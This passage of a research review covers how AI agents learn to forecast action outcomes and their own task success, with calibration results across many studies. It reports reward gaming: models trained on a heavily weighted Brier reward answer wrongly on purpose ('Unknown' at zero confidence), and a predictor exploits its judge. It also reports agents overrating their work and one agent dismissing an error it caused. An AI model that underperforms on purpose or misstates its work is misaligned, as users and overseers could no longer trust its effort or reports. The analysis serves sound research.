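Using a model with 9 billion parameters, ANTE also scored highest on three sets of command-line tasks, in which the agent forecasts whether each command will run without errors and whether the whole task will succeed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it completed 24.7% of tasks, compared with 20.2% for the agent with only a summary and 18.0% for the plain agent. On one of the other two sets, the agent with forecasts but no step credit scored 39%, below the 43% for the agent with only a summary.

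#### What happened to the forecasts

The accuracy of the 32B model's forecasts about checks rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning. The share of forecasts it trusted doubled, and the trusted ones became more accurate. Ge and colleagues don't report how often the checks passed, but always giving the more common answer would get the pass-or-fail part right at least half the time, so 69% is better than guessing but perhaps not by much.

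Some of the increase may also come from better coding. An agent that expects its repairs to work will be right more often when more of them work, even if it is no better at telling a good repair from a bad one. Comparing its forecasts on a fixed set of actions before and after training would separate the two explanations.

The forecasts were also 73% accurate in predicting whether an attempt by the 32B agent had solved the problem. A separate 32B model trained to judge such attempts was 58% accurate, or 63% when it could see a correct solution.

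The agents responded differently to a bug in a Python library, which crashed when a program uploaded a file and gave the request type as a particular kind of text string. The plain agent converted the string to bytes, which Python 3 rejects, and dismissed the new error as outside the task. The summary-only agent made the same conversion, recorded that it had broken 43 tests, and ran out of steps while still fixing them. ANTE used an existing function that works in both versions of Python. It then ran four checks, abstaining from a forecast each time, and found that the remaining failures were network errors that also occurred without its change. It's hard to say how much the forecasts contributed, because careful checking alone could have ruled out the bytes conversion.

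### Using the forecasts to choose an action

A trained forecaster can also be used for lookahead. Suppose each possible result has a score between 0 and U, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest expected score according to its forecasts. That candidate may not be the one that is really best. Ge and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from this kind of mistake, known as a regret bound:

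expected score of the best candidate − expected score of the chosen one ≤ U × √(2δ)

Here δ is the largest forecasting error for any candidate, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the forecast probabilities are exactly right and grows as they move away from the true ones. The proof uses the fact that the agent can pick the wrong candidate only if it overrates that candidate or underrates the best one, so small errors allow only small losses.

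For example, if a test will pass with probability 0.8 and the agent forecasts 0.7, then δ ≈ 0.026. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and no other forecast has a larger error, the chosen candidate's chance of passing is at most 23 percentage points below the best candidate's. Unlike Lu and colleagues' bound, this one has no term for failing to propose the best action, and it doesn't limit the damage from a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

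ANTE's selection method is cruder than the one in the bound. When the agent abstains or forecasts a failure, a program has it write three alternative steps, each with its own forecast. A step scores 3 points if the agent forecasts a pass, 1 if it gives no verdict and 0 if it forecasts a failure, plus another point if the agent expects the command to run cleanly. The program executes the step with the highest score and keeps the original in a tie. Since each forecast is a single word rather than a probability, a step with a 50% chance of passing can beat one with a 90% chance if the agent writes "pass" for the first and "fail" for the second. Ge and colleagues' bound for this version has an extra term that can remain even when the underlying probabilities are perfect.

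Selection raised success from 27.2% to 28.6% for the 7B model, from 46.2% to 48.6% for the 14B model, and from 57.2% to 57.8% for the 32B model, a gain of three tasks. The method uses on average 1.6 times as many tokens as a single attempt, while four full attempts use about four times as many.

Under this scoring rule, a chosen step can be useful even when its forecast is wrong. Agents often run a check to find out what is wrong, and a check that fails may be the most useful one. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, the agent was repairing a program that accepted invalid web addresses. The selected step was to run a script that the agent expected to pass. The script failed, which confirmed the bug, and the agent went on to fix it. The experiments don't include a version that picks at random among the same four steps, so some of the gain may come from trying something else when the agent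 is unsure.

### Practising prediction before learning the task

Agents can also practice prediction separately from acting. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RWML, in which the model first explores an environment and then goes back over its steps. For each step, it reads the history and the action, reasons about the action's effect and writes the observation it expects next. A second model converts the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are similar enough and 0 otherwise. The training doesn't use any information about whether the model completed a task, and afterwards the model works as an ordinary agent.

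This exercise raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. On τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer service tasks, it raised success from 31.9% to 38.8% for Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues then added ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for completing tasks. The models first trained to predict reached 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ²-bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for models given only the ordinary reinforcement learning.

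The results depended heavily on how the model was trained to predict. When it was trained to copy the exact wording of the next observation, it scored 2.8% on ALFWorld, worse than with no training. Using a language model to judge the predictions gave 14.5% at best, partly because the judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited it. To check that the gains came from learning about the environment, Yu and colleagues trained another model on the same data but rewarded it only for using the right format. It scored 15.1% on ALFWorld, barely better than with no training. They concluded that learning to predict observations caused the improvement.

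*Qwen-AgentWorld* applies the idea on a larger scale. The Qwen team reports that training a model to predict observations before training it to complete tasks improved its results on seven agent benchmarks. The team also uses the predictor as a practice environment, since it can create situations that are rare in real environments. For instance, it can return only part of the information an agent asked for, so the agent has to search further.

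The team argues that an agent that can predict feedback before acting should in principle do at least as well as one that can't. That holds if the agent ignores its predictions when it should, which most of the models Qian and colleagues tested apparently didn't do.

### Training on wrong observations and coin flips

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* tests whether this kind of training works because the model learns what its actions do. The researchers followed RWML's method to train three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first earned a reward for predicting the true next observation. The second earned a reward for matching a real observation from a different step, so the rewarded prediction was nearly always wrong for the action taken. The third received a reward of 1 or 0 at random. All three had the same prompts, data and number of training steps, and none received a reward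 for completing tasks.

The researchers then tested each model on ALFWorld, with 64 attempts per task. In one condition the prompt listed the actions possible at each step, while in the other the model had only the general form of the commands and had to write its own. All figures are percentages, and prediction accuracy comes from a separate test.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | pass@1, actions listed | pass@64, actions listed | pass@1, no list | pass@64, no list |
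|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

When the actions were listed, training on true observations roughly reproduced RWML's gain. Mismatched observations gave about nine tenths of that improvement in pass@1, even though they made the model's predictions much worse than before training, and coin flips gave almost three quarters. Without the list, true observations did worst of the three on both measures.

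The pattern also appeared with a different training method, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the answer. With this method and listed actions, true observations gave a pass@1 of 29.3%, compared with 26.7% for mismatched ones. In ScienceWorld, true observations again had the lowest pass@64 of the three conditions. They had a small lead on pass@1, but it means little because all the pass@1 scores there were below 2%.

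#### What the models learned instead

Much of the improvement seems to be in basic competence. The untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps with the list and 98% without it, usually because the command was malformed or impossible. Training reduced these rates to 14–20% and 50–65%, respectively. With the list, it also reduced the share of steps spent in loops from 25% to 2–3%.

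The researchers also had a language model look for steps where the agent considered more than one action or changed its mind. It found more such steps after every kind of training, though they were still a small minority. The labels are rough, since a manual review confirmed only 40 of 60 cases that the model had labeled as a change of mind.

Another test compared the models at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld. The model trained on true observations gave the real next observation about 10,000 times higher odds, relative to a wrong one, than the model trained on mismatched observations did. Yet the two models chose similar actions after reasoning, so the first model's much greater knowledge of the environment had little effect on what it did.

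It is less clear why random rewards help at all. RWML's control, which rewarded only correct formatting, gained 2 points on ALFWorld, whereas random rewards gained 19. The gap may arise because this form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt and learns only from differences in their rewards. If almost every answer has the right format, there is little to learn from, while random rewards nearly always produce differences. That would explain why the formatting reward had so little effect, but not why random rewards made the model a better agent.

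The rewards in the other two versions also helped more than random ones. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among a model's predictions for the same example, pass@1 with listed actions fell from 37.3% to 28.4% for true observations and from 34.6% to 31.7% for mismatched ones. So a model can learn something useful even from trying to match the wrong observation, perhaps the typical wording of the environment's responses and the objects that appear in them.

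#### How far the challenge reaches

Given these results, an agent that practises prediction may complete more tasks for reasons unrelated to knowing what its actions do. Comparing it with an untrained model is therefore not enough to show that this knowledge caused the improvement. When actions were listed, true information still gave the best chance of success in a single attempt, which is usually what matters on a live system. Its advantage over mismatched observations had disappeared by eight attempts.

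The starting model was also weak. It failed to act on most of its steps, so almost any training that made it more orderly could improve it a lot, and a stronger agent would have less room to improve. Random rewards produced smaller gains on VisualWebArena with a model that reads images. The share of tasks completed in one attempt rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, and the number completed at least once in 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80 out of 201. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and others may respond differently to random rewards.

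The experiments also leave part of the case for RWML untested, because they stop before the second stage, task training. Mismatched observations might prepare a model for that stage as well as true ones do, or true observations might help only once task training rewards the model for using what it has learned. The researchers cite a Rubik's Cube study that supports the second possibility. It found that models whose internal states represented the cube more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

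Finally, these agents practised prediction but did not have to predict when they acted. The ALFWorld test prompts include instructions to give reasoning and an action, but don't mention the next observation. An agent that writes a forecast just before each action can use it more directly, so the findings may not apply to ANTE.

### Whether ANTE's controls are enough

ANTE's design partly addresses the objection. Its plain agent was also trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with a reward for completing them, which makes it a much stronger comparison than an untrained model. That agent could also have learned to write valid commands and stop repeating itself, so those habits probably don't explain the 6.2-point gap.

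But the controls only remove parts of the system. One removes the summary and forecast, another removes just the forecast, and a third removes the trust reward and step credit. None of them keeps the whole system and gives it false information. The 3.0 points from the trust reward and step credit could therefore come from rewarding accurate forecasts, or from almost any way of giving different steps different credit. If coin flips make an agent consider more options, random step credit might too.

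ANTE's results outside coding also suggest that the agents learned something more general than how software responds to commands. Ge and colleagues gave the 32B models eleven sets of reasoning problems without tools. ANTE averaged 83.3% and the plain agent 77.1%. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, ANTE solved five more. Knowing which tests an edit will break shouldn't help with competition mathematics, so the agents may have learned a general habit of checking their work. In one example, ANTE found an answer to a programming puzzle and then traced it through the code several times, while the plain agent made a mistake in its only trace.

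Two more versions of ANTE would help show whether accurate forecasts explain the gain. In one, the agent would write the same block before each action, but the prediction loss would use check results from other steps. In the other, the agent would learn to forecast from the true results, but the program would assign the trust rewards at random, as often as before. If either version also reached about 57%, accurate forecasts would not explain the part of the gain that version was testing. If both fell towards 51%, the case for learning from accurate forecasts would be much stronger.

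### Training on what the agent wants to know

Even when training uses true observations, most of an observation may be irrelevant to the agent's next decision. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* proposes a different target, agent-authored world modeling. The method prompts the agent to state what it needs to know before it acts, then builds training examples from changes in the environment that are relevant to the answer.

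An agent about to edit `parse_date` in the shop's program might ask which other parts of the program rely on how it handles blank dates. The useful training examples would be past edits that broke such code, and the agent wouldn't have to learn to reproduce the full output of a test run. This could help with the few steps that determine whether a task succeeds, as long as the agent recognizes what it needs to ask about. It won't ask about the sales report, for example, if it has never considered it. This method also needs a mismatched control, because having to ask a good question before acting could improve the agent's choices even if the training supplied the wrong answer.

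## How well agents forecast their own success

ANTE agents mostly forecast the result of their next check, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs a forecast for the whole task. Agents usually overestimate their chance of completing the task, often by 30 percentage points or more. Their forecasts can still be useful if they are higher for tasks the agents complete than for tasks they fail, but studies disagree about how well agents distinguish the two.

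### From single answers to whole tasks

Kaddour and colleagues adapted their measure P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", from P(IK), an older measure for single answers that gives the probability that "I know" the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK) from the question alone. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share of correct ones as the target.

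Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, learned to do this well for new trivia questions, where its estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. After training on trivia alone, its performance on other subjects was uneven, with an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.61 for completing stories. The Brier score for stories was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, because the model gave nearly all of them low estimates. Training on all four subjects raised the AUROC to 0.88 for Python functions and 0.85 for stories.

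P(IK) might reflect a model's own knowledge, or only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average estimate was 5 to 7 points higher for the questions it alone got right than for those the other alone got right. The estimates therefore partly reflected each model's own knowledge, but the small gap suggests that they mostly tracked general difficulty.

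Predicting whether an agent will complete a task is harder than predicting whether it will answer a trivia question correctly, because the task depends on many steps. For example, whether an agent can repair a shop's invoices depends on what it finds in the code, whether it notices the sales report, and how well it recovers from its own mistakes.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues ran coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, forecast whether the first would succeed. It could read and search the code but couldn't run it. Before the work, it saw only the task and the original code. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In another version, it was prompted to look for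 bugs in the finished change before forecasting.

| Model and share of tasks completed | When the forecast was made | Mean forecast (%) | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70 | 0.62 | 0.50–0.75 |
| | After | 73 | 0.58 | 0.46–0.70 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61 | 0.55 | 0.42–0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99 | 0.53 | not reported |
| | After | 77 | 0.51 | not reported |
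| | After, looking for bugs | 62 | 0.57 | 0.43–0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64 | 0.64 | 0.49–0.78 |
| | After | 61 | 0.55 | 0.42–0.67 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47 | 0.64 | 0.51–0.76 |

Every average forecast was at least 20 percentage points above the actual success rate. All nine sets of forecasts had worse Brier scores than always answering 50% would have. Of the forecasts for failed tasks, 62% were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for completed tasks were below 30%.

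The forecasts were not much better at ranking tasks. Only one of the seven reported intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the level of chance. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work, with less information, than in an ordinary review afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the finished change didn't help.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible change distracts the forecaster from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing a tidy change that seemed logical, it gave 82%, but the change failed.

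The forecaster may have been more overconfident because it couldn't run any tests and had to judge the code by reading it. Using the same model to write and judge the change may also have contributed, since a mistake that seemed reasonable to the agent writing the code could easily seem reasonable to the forecaster. Simple favouritism doesn't explain the inflated forecasts, though. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets of changes.

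#### Confidence that falls as the agent works

Agents' forecasts of their own success tended to fall as they worked. Between the 25% and 75% points of a run, the average dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Falling confidence was a poor sign that a run was going wrong, because the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A rule that stopped the agent whenever its confidence fell would have stopped 97% of Claude's runs.

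GPT's calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32 to 0.19 as its forecasts dropped towards its true success rate, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Gemini may be an exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though that estimate is rough because it completed only 22 tasks.

### Looking for bugs

In the ordinary reviews, the forecasters noted what was good about a change and rarely tried to find a case where it would break. The bug-finding prompt made them look for such cases. In one task, the agent had to make a library website's search return a new identifier. It added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finder had noticed that later code would leave the field out of the response and had given it 25%.

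Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It raised the average cost of a forecast from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most attempts fail, a prompt that lowers every forecast will improve calibration, even if it doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the forecasts fell for successes and for failures. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so the prompt had only made them lower overall. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points and Claude's by 8 and 16, which would help distinguish the two, but neither model's difference is statistically significant.

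A uniform shift doesn't require a new prompt, because a developer can correct the forecasts afterwards using a record of past results. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each stated probability p with the formula

recalibrated forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·p + b))

where a and b are the numbers that best fit the record. For example, a = 1 and b = −1.35 turn a forecast of 50% into 30%, 73% into 35% and 90% into 39%.

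Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But as long as the scaling's slope, a, is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the AUROC remains 0.58. With such a weak ranking, well-calibrated forecasts must mostly be near 35%, and a user learns little more from them than that GPT completes about a third of these tasks.

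### Letting the model decline work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how models use their forecasts when failure costs money. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and the model could decline any contract. It gave a forecast for each contract and saw the results of those it accepted. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them.

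Every model stayed overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% even after repeated failures. The models mostly accepted contracts with a forecast above some threshold and declined the rest, but their forecasts were too high, which made their decisions worse. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts over time, only about half by the fifth, and began to make a profit, although its AUROC did not improve.

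To see why caution helped, suppose a model accepts a share t of the contracts it can complete and a share f of those it can't. Since there are equal numbers of both,

average profit per contract = ½ × (t − f)

A model that accepts every contract, or accepts contracts at random, earns zero on average. One that accepts 70% of the contracts it would complete (t = 0.7) and 30% of those it would fail (f = 0.3) earns $0.20 per contract. Being more selective therefore raises earnings only if the model has some ability to tell the two groups apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had that ability but had been accepting too many contracts to benefit from it. The test probably made the two groups easier to distinguish than usual, because its contracts came from tasks that either every model in the original set had solved or every one had failed.

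In a separate test on 1,140 short Python tasks, all the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. More capable Claude models were better calibrated and seemed to rank tasks better, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In both experiments, Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning to get forecasts made before any work on the task.

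They also asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. Only four ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw. Their confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, which improved the ranking. It then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, which left the ranking worse than at the start.

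Barkan and colleagues put the question to the agent doing the work, which could run code, while Kaddour and colleagues put it to a separate agent that they prompted to consider signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may depend as much on such details as on how the work is going.

### Small models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much larger one, on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands in a terminal. Each model forecast its own success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the forecasts. They then measured each model's success rate over up to 32 attempts per task. The table shows each model's success rate and how many percentage points too high its average forecast was.

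| Model | TBLite, success (%) | TBLite, excess forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1, success (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, excess forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 38 | 21.6 | 41 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 22 | 31.5 | 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 13 | 62.3 | 15 |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not by enough. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. Forecasting its true overall success rate for every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.20. On a task that required a server with token-based login, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so Qwen's forecast may have reflected how manageable the task sounded more than what Qwen could do.

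### Models released since mid-2026

There is less evidence on newer models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then rate their work out of 100. It compared each rating with the share of hidden tests the new program passed, so the ratings estimate the quality of the work rather than the probability of success. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little connection with their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, sometimes giving a rating in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50.

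Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Its programs passed about 97% of the tests on average, which left almost no room to overrate them, so its low predictions may not mean that it had become a better judge. On one very hard program, the source code of the PHP language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in these answers was 98%, and 81% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 81 such answers, with an average confidence of 94%, and 89% were right. It also reported low confidence more often, and only one of the six answers it rated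 below 60% was right.

This is a small study by one author at a company. Its grading program marked some correct answers wrong, so it overstates the models' overconfidence. The results fit Barkan and colleagues' finding that Claude models were becoming better calibrated while GPT models were not. But neither study of newer models includes estimates of the probability of completing a whole task, or any self-assessments by GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

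### Consulting a record of similar tasks

Platt scaling treats every forecast of 80% the same way, even if the agent's 80% is reliable for calendar entries and far too high for online orders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Confidence Comes from Experience* with a method called XConf. After the model finishes a task and states its confidence, XConf finds the 50 most similar past tasks that had a similar stated confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. The model then reads summaries of these tasks, including a lesson it wrote about each, and states its confidence again. The final forecast is the average of that share and the model's new confidence.

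The table compares this with the model's original forecast on AppWorld, a set of tasks that use everyday apps.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, XConf | ECE, stated | ECE, XConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

XConf also raises the AUROC because, unlike Platt scaling, it can change the order of the forecasts. It needs grades from an outside source. When the models graded their own past work, using those grades was worse than having none, because the models marked their confident mistakes as successes. Grades from a separate language model, which matched the true grades 91% of the time, preserved most of the benefit. A developer with enough graded tasks could instead train the model to forecast better, as *Can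 an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does.

The unaided forecasts in these experiments ranked tasks much better than those Kaddour and colleagues collected. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. The tasks were easier than those in SWE-bench Pro, the models were different, and each model wrote its change in a single call and rated its own work. The published figures can't show which of these differences mattered, so users would need to measure ranking accuracy on their own tasks.

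### What an inflated forecast is good for

If an agent's forecasts rank tasks well, a user can choose a cutoff from past results without relying on the forecasts as exact probabilities. Zhang and colleagues discarded the 10% of AppWorld runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest XConf forecasts, which raised the success rate from 80.5% to 89.2%. Discarding only failures would have raised it to 89.4%, so almost every discarded run had failed. The shop's owner could ask a programmer to check the repairs with the lowest forecasts, even if the agent succeeds at only 70% of the repairs it forecasts at 90%.

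The cutoff may stop working when the model or the type of task changes. On SWE-bench Verified, a record from a different set of coding tasks worked about as well as one from the benchmark itself. But records from a different type of work, such as reasoning problems for a coding agent, typically reduced the AUROC by 0.08.

If the forecasts don't rank tasks by how likely the agent is to succeed, a stricter cutoff rejects good work at the same rate as bad. The owner can still use the agent's average success rate to decide whether the agent is worth using and to estimate how many failures to expect, but finding those failures takes tests or human review. Asking more models may not help either. When Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts from three models before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

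## Rewarding accurate forecasts without distorting the actions

A developer can correct an agent's inflated forecasts using a record of past results, or train the agent to forecast better by rewarding it when its stated probability is close to the result. But the agent also chooses its actions, so it might earn this reward by choosing ones whose results are easy to forecast.

### Why the Brier reward favours the true probability

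Suppose an agent states a probability c that it will complete a task, and Y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A common reward is 1 − (c − Y)², which is one minus the Brier score of that forecast. If the true chance of success is p, the average penalty has the same two parts as the Brier score for identical forecasts:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

and so the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

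The forecast appears only in the last term, which is zero when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success averages a reward of 0.79 if it states 30%, and 0.54 if it states 80%. Statisticians call a reward strictly proper when only stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. Some reasonable-looking rewards are not strictly proper. With 1 − |c − Y|, for example, the same agent would do best to state 0%.

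### Training step-by-step confidence on the final result

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara applied this reward to an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Every step of an attempt had the same label, success or failure, depending on how the attempt ended.

The first experiments were offline, so the model learned from recorded attempts and never acted on its own choices. The table shows how well its confidence ranked steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones. The last column gives the score of a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

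| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The formula beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. Failed attempts tend to run longer than successful ones, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. When Hathidara controlled for step number and length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence fell to about chance. So the agent had learned more than its position in the attempt. The WebShop result is rough because it rests on only about 20 successes.

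In the online experiments, the agent trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, with a reward that gave equal weight to completing the task and forecasting well. Across four versions of the reward, its calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Over all steps, the trained agents' Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 were no better than the score from always forecasting the success rate.

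The first three steps of each attempt provide better evidence, because the step number barely predicts the result there. On these steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

#### Hard tasks and bad attempts

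An agent can rank steps well by recognising which tasks are hard or which attempts are going badly. Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the first three steps, the AUROC for this comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant gain in any of the four versions. Few tasks had both kinds of attempt, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. In TextWorld, the AUROC did improve early in the attempt, but Hathidara couldn't tell whether the forecast reward caused this or the agent had just become more consistent about stating a confidence.

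The ALFWorld agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could tell this to some extent from its first step. An agent like this might warn the shop's owner that it usually fails at repairs involving dates. It would be less useful for noticing, halfway through a repair it can often do, that this attempt has gone wrong.

### When failure is easier to predict than success

The term p(1 − p) in the average reward depends on the action but not on the forecast. It is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when success or failure is certain, so the forecast reward is higher for actions with predictable results.

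Let the task reward be Y and the forecast reward have weight k. An agent that forecasts honestly then earns on average

p + k[1 − p(1 − p)]

Suppose the agent can attempt a proper repair of the invoices, with a 60% chance of success, or a careless one, with a 5% chance. The expected reward is 0.6 + 0.76k for the proper repair and 0.05 + 0.9525k for the careless one. At k = 1, the proper repair has the higher expected reward, 1.36 against about 1.00. At k = 3, the careless repair does, with about 2.91 against 2.88. The two are equal when k = 0.55/0.1925, or about 2.86. Above that weight, an agent that maximises its expected reward will choose the careless repair and accurately forecast its 5% chance of success.

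In general, an action with a lower chance of success q beats one with a higher chance p when

k > 1 / (1 − p − q)

provided that p and q add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1 or more, no weight makes the worse action pay. The right-hand side is never below 1, so a forecast reward with no more weight than the task reward is safe. Agents can often guarantee failure, for instance by stopping at once, which makes q zero. At k = 2, this pays for every task with less than a 50% chance of success.

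The effective weight can be higher than it looks. If a developer adds up the scores of 20 forecasts in one attempt but rewards success once, k is 20 for the whole attempt. Hathidara avoided this by crediting each step only with the score of its own forecast.

### Models that learned to answer wrongly

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this distortion in small models trained to answer questions and state their confidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The first three columns cover a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed, and the last two cover sets of mathematics problems.

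| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With only the Brier reward, the model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. At k = 2, it lost proportionally more accuracy on the harder HotpotQA questions, as the formula predicts, and gave up completely on DeepMath. But its accuracy on the hard BigMath problems, only about a third of which it got right, barely changed, so training doesn't always produce the behaviour that earns the most under the formula.

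At equal weight, accuracy stayed close to what training on correctness alone produced. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model maximizes this reward, on average, by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Their 7B model answered 62.1% of the altered HotpotQA questions correctly with an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness. They also showed that a logarithmic score, another strictly proper reward, lacks this guarantee because its penalty has no limit. Tan and colleagues calculate that a logarithmic score at equal weight rewards certain failure more than an attempt whose chance of success is below about 65%.

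No published experiment seems to have shown an agent choosing a predictable failure over a likely success. In Hathidara's online ALFWorld experiments, agents succeeded in 18.9% to 20.3% of attempts after training with the forecast rewards, compared with 20.1% before. This is weak evidence that the rewards don't distort agents' choices, because the weight was in the range where the theory predicts no distortion. Training agents at k = 3 or more would be a better test. ANTE's rule against rewarding correct "no verdict" forecasts guards against a similar distortion.

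### Giving the forecaster a stake in success

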